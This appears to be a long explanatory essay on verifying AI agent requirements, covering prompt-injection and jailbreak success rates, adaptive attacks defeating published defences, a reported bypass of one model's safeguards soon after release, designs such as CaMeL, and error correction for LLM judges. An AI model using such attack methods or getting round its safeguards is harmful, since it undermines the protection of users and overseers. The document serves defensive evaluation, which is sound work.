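The first form is the easiest to repeat and compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives results on 1,804 attacks selected from public competitions. The attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt, 0.7% within ten attempts and 1.0% within fifteen. The fifteen-attempt rate was 4.8% for the slightly older Claude Opus 5, 9.2% for the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others.

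The card's 0.1% comes from five successes in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper limit would be about 0.15% at 95% confidence. But many runs shared a scenario, so the real uncertainty is larger. A safety classifier also diverted 23% of the runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the result applies to the combined system.

A low success rate for old attacks may be a poor guide to the rate for new ones, as Anthropic warns. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12. Ma and colleagues found a similar problem with far less effort. One filter blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, but after six rounds of automated revision, 28% of attacks succeeded.

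Attack success rates also vary by setting. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with up to 200.

The second form measures the attacker's effort. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attackers needed on average about 12 attempts per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. Models had been much less robust in an earlier competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that ten queries from a set of proven attacks were enough to make most models violate nearly every policy tested.

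A testing company spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to write working attack code for known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. If discoveries arrive at a constant rate, 74 hours without one shows with 95% confidence only that the mean time to find one is at least about 25 hours. The result also depends on what counts as a breach. In four sessions the testers got working code, but only by also using a less capable model. Anthropic doesn't treat these as breaches by Fable 5.1 alone, but a buyer who cared about the end result might count them.

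A certificate covers every member of a defined set, including attacks that nobody has thought of. BEAVER's adversarial contexts don't provide this coverage, because testers sampled them from a fixed collection. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) provides a certificate for a small formal model of an agent whose language model reads untrusted text. A computer-checked proof shows that no request to send a message gets through, whatever the language model writes. The proof applies to one plan of action, and another plan needs its own proof. Such a proof is possible because the agent's design removes the need to predict what the language model will do.

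### Separating untrusted text from decisions

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, published in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one language model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from, and checks the company's policies before every tool call.

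CaMeL trusts the user, whereas the refund company has to treat its customers as possible attackers. It would therefore base the plan on its own instructions and handle the customer's message as data:

```
details = reader(message, "order number and email address")
result  = check_identity(details)
if result.success:
    refund(result.account, details.order)
```

Whatever the customer writes, the reader can return only values for these fields, so it cannot remove the identity check or add a second payment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted text may determine which branch of the plan runs, but it cannot create a new one.

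The values themselves can still be wrong. A thief who has stolen the right personal details will pass the check. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that separating the two models doesn't necessarily protect data, which is why CaMeL also has policies. The company could add one that allows refunds only to the card used for the original purchase. Because the plan is a program, engineers can also examine it before it runs. CaMeLoT does this with temporal logic, which is well suited to rules such as "no refund until verified".

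Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a benchmark of 112 professional tasks and found that the separation reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the researchers first had to add descriptions of the output formats.

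On a separate set of 949 attacks, the average success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent put text from an untrusted source into its instructions to another, which accepted them as trusted. In contract terms, the second agent's guarantee assumed trusted instructions, but the first agent never guaranteed to provide them. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass such text through a separate data channel. No attack then succeeded, but average performance on the professional tasks fell by a further 3.2 points.

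GPT-5.5 also resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, so for that model the experiment can show the design's drawbacks but not its benefit, which would appear only against stronger attacks. Ma and colleagues provide some evidence of that benefit from adaptive attacks on other models. They found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it reduced ordinary task completion more than any other on four of the five models tested. Progent and ROPE, two other designs that restrict an agent's actions, reduced it by at most 7 points, though 7.7% of adaptive attacks still succeeded against Progent on GPT-4o-mini.

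The separation reduces an agent's usefulness more when the task leaves more open. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list stored on a web page, the agent has to take instructions from text that an attacker may have written. Without any defence, standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of such cases, compared with 43.3% when the user had specified the whole task. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that most defences cannot support tasks that depend on context the agent reads while working. The company would probably lose little by adopting the separation for refunds, because they follow a fixed procedure, but a general assistant would become much less useful.

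### Whether attack cost predicts breaches

If a general assistant can't work under those restrictions, its buyer has to rely on measurements of how much effort an attack takes. The dispute is then about whether systems that take more effort to break in testing are also breached less often in use.

The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how hard this is to judge from one case. Anthropic reports that testers spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Within three days, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards, and it restricted access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method only unlocked routine defensive security work that weaker models could also do, and a new classifier now blocks the method more than 99% of the time.

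The testers had predicted that a universal jailbreak would be hard to find, and this narrow bypass didn't contradict them. A buyer who took the test as a promise that nobody would get round the safeguards would say the promise was broken within days. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic rejected another claimed jailbreak, saying that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information. For a fair comparison, a breach must be defined before release, and someone other than the developer must apply the definition. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by the capability they add, how many tasks they work on, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others can obtain the method. The last two together roughly measure how difficult an attack is.

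Data for a proper test is starting to accumulate. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the prompt-injection competition between late 2025 and August 2026, as well as a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in commercial use. Before each release, developers could publish the cost to first success for a named attacker. An independent body could then offer the same reward for breaking each released system and record how long the first confirmed breach takes. The reward should be the same because popular systems attract more attackers. Counting only reported breaches would miss those nobody noticed.

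Suppose the body compares 20 pairs of systems, with no system in more than one pair. If the system that cost more to break in testing lasts longer in at least 15 pairs, buyers could put attack cost in a contract with some confidence, because chance alone would produce that result only about 2% of the time. If that system lasts longer in only about half the pairs, red-teaming would still help find faults to fix, but a requirement that must hold against an attacker would have to rely on certificates and on designs that keep untrusted text away from decisions.

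## Who decides whether a run met the requirement

A failure rate is calculated from verdicts on individual runs, so it depends on who or what gives those verdicts. A program can check whether a run followed the refund rule. But the company probably also has requirements such as "The agent shall not promise a customer anything that the company does not offer", and no program can recognise every way of wording a promise. A person or a language model has to judge each conversation, and both make mistakes.

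Engineers disagree about what to do with requirements that a program can't check. Some would make them non-binding goals, written with "should" instead of "shall". Others reply that this leaves out most of what people want from an agent, and that a fallible judge is good enough if the tester measures its errors and corrects for them. A third group doubts that rules are the best way to describe good conduct and would give the agent reasons instead.

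### How checker errors distort a low failure rate

Suppose the agent makes an unauthorised promise in 0.1% of conversations. The checker catches 90% of these violations but also wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. In 100,000 conversations, the average result would be:

| Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with an unauthorised promise | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 without one | 999 | 98,901 |

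The checker flags 1,089 conversations, so the reported rate is about 1.09%, eleven times the true rate. An agent that never made such a promise would still have a reported rate of 1%. It would also nearly always fail the 299-run test for a 1% limit, because the chance of 299 conversations without a false alarm is 5%.

Missed violations distort this test much less. If the checker caught 90% of violations and never raised a false alarm, the tester could allow for the misses by running 332 conversations instead of 299.

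When the tester knows both error rates, a formula published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978 recovers the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that act as judges. Written for failures, it is

```
true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)
```

In the example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1%. The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. A tester who thought that rate was 0.9% would calculate a failure rate of 0.21%, and one who thought it was 1.1% would get a negative number.

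### Estimating the checker's own error rates

In practice, the tester has to estimate the checker's error rates from conversations that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the margin of error. Let r be the true failure rate, R the reported rate, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

```
R(1 − R)/n  +  r² × D(1 − D)/m1  +  (1 − r)² × F(1 − F)/m0
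----------------------------------------------------------
                        (D − F)²
```

Here n is the number of conversations that the checker judged, m1 the number of labelled violations and m0 the number of labelled good conversations. With 100,000 judged conversations, 100 labelled violations and 1,000 labelled good conversations, the 95% margin around an estimate of 0.1% is about ±0.7 percentage points. About 99% of the variance comes from the false-alarm term, so running the checker on more conversations would hardly narrow the margin. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to find out which error matters more, then using most of the remaining labels to measure that error, which in this example means labelling good conversations.

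*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. If an agent is exactly at a 1% limit, the checker in the example flags 1.89% of its conversations. The test starts from this figure and lowers it to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about the checker. With 10,000 judged conversations and the same labels as before, the agent passes if the checker flags fewer than about 1.33%. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% would still fail about one time in six. If the tester knew the checker's error rates exactly, the cutoff would be 1.67%, and this agent would almost never fail. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap.

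They also prove that a judge improves on human labels alone only if it is accurate enough. The checker in the example is not accurate enough when the failure rate is 1% and the labelled conversations are a random sample. Even with unlimited verdicts from the checker, the margin of error is about 17% wider than with the labels alone. If the checker's false-alarm rate were 0.1%, the margin would be about half as wide.

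A company can avoid most of this difficulty by having people read every flagged conversation. In the example, they would read 1,089 conversations instead of 100,000 and confirm 90 violations. Dividing 90 by the detection rate gives the true total of 100. False alarms then only add reading time. The company still needs to know what share of violations the checker misses, and real violations are too rare to measure that, so the tester has to plant some.

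### A sequential test for imprecise verdicts

Younes and Simmons dealt with a similar problem in 2002. When one probability is nested inside another, a smaller statistical test judges each run, and that test can be wrong. They adapted Wald's sequential test to allow for these errors. The tester needs only an upper bound on each error rate.

Each hypothesis then gives a range for the share of runs that the checker passes. As an example, we can use the earlier hypotheses of 99.5% and 98.5% success and assume that the checker wrongly flags at most 0.5% of good runs and misses at most 10% of bad ones.

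| True success rate | Share of runs that the checker passes |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99.00% to 99.55% |
| 98.5% | 98.01% to 98.65% |

After each run, the tester calculates Wald's ratio using the values in these ranges least favourable to a verdict, and gives that verdict only if the ratio still crosses the limit. (The paper's adapted stopping conditions swap the two hypotheses, as the originals do.) Accepting an agent takes 826 runs without a flag, compared with 292 if the checker is perfect.

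If the two ranges overlap, the test can never end, because a value in both ranges explains any results equally well under either hypothesis. In this example, the overlap begins when the bound on false alarms reaches about 0.85%, so the tester could not reach a verdict using the checker with a 1% false-alarm rate, however many runs they did. They would have to move the hypotheses further apart or find a better checker.

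Younes and Simmons could make their checker more accurate just by running the inner test for longer. Asking a language model the same question several times doesn't reliably improve accuracy, because the model can repeat its mistakes. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) found that taking the majority of three verdicts added cost without a measurable gain.

### Language models as judges

Mohammadi's experiment is similar to the refund example. A scripted agent on a simulated support desk looks up the customer and the order, checks that the order is eligible for a refund, and pays it. Mohammadi created 300 faulty runs by changing one step in a correct run each time, so the right verdict on every run was known without asking a person.

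One judge, the small model Qwen2.5 14B, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of runs for each of four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, such as skipping the eligibility check. These rates don't show that it detected the faults, because nothing it read contained information about them and it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. It flagged 33% of all correct runs. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

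Those 100 runs are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, a judge with that rate would be wrong about nearly half the runs it flagged. The judge also did badly on the requirement about promises. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply in each of 50 runs, and the step-by-step judge caught only nine. It flagged one of the promises in all eight runs where it appeared, but flagged the other three in only one of 42 runs. A program with eight fixed rules caught every skipped eligibility check without a false alarm, but it didn't read the replies, so it caught no invented promises.

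Larger models probably do better, but their errors are still large compared with a 1% limit. In *DailySafe* (2026), a test of safety in everyday conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with a manual audit on 269 of 300 safety verdicts, or 89.7%. A tester can't use this figure to correct a failure rate, because it doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) reports the two kinds of error separately. It compares the answers agents give with and without memories of earlier tasks. A person checked the verdicts of an older judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 855 pairs of answers.

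| Answers | Unsafe, according to the person | Unsafe, according to the judge | Safe answers wrongly flagged | Unsafe answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 9.7% | 13.3% | 35 of 772 | 4 of 83 |
| With memory | 20.7% | 33.6% | 112 of 678 | 2 of 177 |

Memory raised the share of unsafe answers by 20 percentage points according to the judge, but by 11 points according to the person's labels. The judge's false-alarm rate was 4.5% without memory and 16.5% with it. A tester who used the 4.5% rate to correct the judge's results with memory would estimate that 32% of those answers were unsafe, barely better than the uncorrected 33.6%.

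The correction formula remains valid when the share of bad runs changes, as Lee and colleagues show, but only if the judge's mistakes depend on nothing except whether the run was good or bad. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when they also depend on which model wrote the answer. The formula divides by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, so a small difference magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In tests on biology questions, one judge had a difference of 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models could make the worse model appear better with high confidence. A supplier therefore has to measure the judge's errors again on each new version of the agent.

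The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four small commercial models the same agent runs with differently worded safety policies. Rewordings that three annotators had certified as keeping the same meaning still changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the original prompt did. For three of the four models, the one that changed the most verdicts only moved the exceptions into their own section. With the larger GPT-5.6-sol, rewording changed no more verdicts than a rerun. A contract that relies on a model as judge should therefore fix both the model's version and the exact text of its instructions.

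A judge's reliability also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A refund agent's mistakes are more like bad advice than threats, so judges may be less reliable at catching them.

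### Errors made before the first run

Using rules that a program can check can avoid the need for judges at run time, but somebody still has to translate the English requirement into a formal one. If the translation is wrong, the program will correctly apply the wrong rule. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for this reason, citing a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were semantically correct.

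The figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well models translate English descriptions of simple puzzles, such as stacking blocks, into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL problem lists the objects, the starting state and the goal so that a planning program can find a solution. Without examples, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time and a solvable problem 94.4% of the time, but a problem that matched the description only 24.8% of the time. The 34.2% figure is for Gemma 2 27B after additional training on the task.

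Zuo and colleagues checked each translation by comparing it with a reference version. Their program turns both versions into graphs of objects and facts, adding any facts that the goal implies but leaves unstated. It then tries to pair up the objects so that the graphs match. A translation can therefore use different names or leave out facts the goal implies and still count as correct. Many of the errors came from models adding object types that the puzzles don't use, so the low scores partly reflect formal mistakes rather than misunderstandings of the English.

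Those scores no longer describe the best models. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models about 60 Planetarium problems and up to two chances to repair each answer. GPT-5.5 ended with 93% correct without an example and 98% with one, and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right.

On harder problems involving time and quantities, the two models' translations passed every automatic check 93% to 100% of the time, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference exactly. A translation can differ from the reference and still have the same meaning, which no program could test for on these problems, so the true accuracy lies somewhere in between. One of the automatic checks used a language model to compare the translation with the English. A manual audit of 24 of these comparisons, all made by the older GPT-4.1-mini, found that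 only 13 verdicts were right.

PDDL describes puzzles to solve and not prohibitions, so none of these percentages apply directly to the refund rule. But the refund rule can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a translator, human or machine, writes

```
P≤0.01 [F (closed and refunded and not checked)]
```

Here `closed` is true at the last step of a conversation, and the other two labels record whether the log contains a refund and a successful identity check. In English, the formula limits the share of conversations that end with a refund and no identity check, which sounds right. It also correctly classifies the three conversations a tester would probably try first.

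| Conversation | Original rule | Mistranslation |
|---|---|---|
| Check, then refund | Complies | Complies |
| No refund | Complies | Complies |
| Refund, no check | Violates | Violates |
| Refund, then check | Violates | Complies |

An agent that always pays first and checks afterwards satisfies this formula on every run. The agent would pass a test of any length, and a proof that the checker implements the formula would still be valid. A monitor like Agent-C, which allows a call as long as the run could still comply, would let every refund through because a check might follow.

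To find such errors, two people can translate the rule separately, and a program can then find the shortest conversation on which their versions disagree. Rereading the formula is a poor substitute. Here the program would find a refund followed by a check, and whoever wrote the original sentence could immediately say which verdict is right. This method misses an error only if both translators make it.

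### Reasons instead of rules

A correct translation doesn't help if the rule is bad. Suppose the company wants good advice about broken kettles and writes "The agent shall suggest a repair before a return". The agent would have to suggest repairing a kettle that has melted. Adding an exception for melted kettles would fix that case but not others that nobody foresaw. An agent that understood why the company prefers repairs, for instance because they are cheaper and quicker for the customer, could handle the melted kettle and the unforeseen cases.

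Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models takes this approach. It replaces an earlier list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The refund company could similarly set an absolute rule for payments and explain the reasons behind its requirements for advice.

A document that gives reasons is harder to use as a requirement, because a supplier and a buyer can read it carefully and still disagree about a particular reply. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) nevertheless tried to measure how well models follow published descriptions of their behaviour. In *SpecEval*, they tested 16 models against OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and a set of rules from Google. They split the documents into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to help write 20 test prompts for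 each.

In Ahmed and colleagues' main measure, a developer's own model judges whether that developer's models follow its document. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These figures can't be used to rank the developers, because each had a different document and judge. Nor do the figures estimate failure rates in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to produce a mix of compliant and non-compliant replies. The test gives no direct evidence about the 2026 constitution, since all the models date from 2025 or earlier and the 2023 constitution was a list of principles.

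One statement in the Model Spec instructed models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to offer only disclaimers and generic advice when doing so. Several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, and the judges marked these replies as violations. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the statement's wording and the judges' literal reading of it. This supports giving reasons for requirements, since a reader who knew the purpose was to keep people alive would have approved the replies. A statement that refusals should be short and free of preaching was much easier to judge, which suggests that a rule can sometimes specify style.

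### How often experts agree

How to settle the dispute over checkers depends on how often independent experts reach the same verdict on the same run. If they nearly always agree, a tester can measure a model's errors against their verdicts and use a formula to correct for those errors. If they often disagree, the formula has no true rate to recover.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) had pairs of annotators judge whether agents had respected the stated safety boundaries. They agreed on 128 of 160 runs, or 80%. If the two annotators made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about 11% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with individual annotators 78.1% of the time. *Chain of Risk* (2026) had people and models rate the severity of harmful reasoning from 1 to 5. Two people gave the same score 80.9% of the time, and a person and a model did so 84.7% of the time. Judging by these agreement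 rates, a model can replace a single human judge, but neither is reliable enough to verify a 1% limit on failures.

Agreement was much higher in *LPS-Bench* (2026), where two annotators received a safety criterion written for each case. They disagreed on 6 of 216 runs, and the model DeepSeek-R1 matched their verdict on 202 of the other 210. The criteria may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks differed from those in the other two studies and both annotators were internal. But the result suggests a company can remove much of the disagreement by writing more specific requirements.

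Overall agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. Two experts who each flagged 1% of conversations at random would agree on 98% of them and almost never flag the same one. A better measure is the number of conversations both experts flagged divided by the number that at least one flagged.

The refund company could run a small experiment to settle whether an explanation of what it wants, and why, can serve as a requirement. It would give several hundred conversations, some with planted violations, to experts who did not help write the requirement and cannot see one another's verdicts. Half the experts would receive the explanation, and half a specific condition, such as a list of everything the agent may offer. If the experts with the explanation agreed on which conversations to flag nearly as consistently as those with the condition, the explanation could serve as the requirement,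 with a model as judge and people to check its errors. If they agreed much less consistently, the explanation could still guide training, but a contract would need the condition. If even the experts with the condition couldn't agree on which conversations broke it, the company would have to rewrite the requirement, because a better judge would not help.
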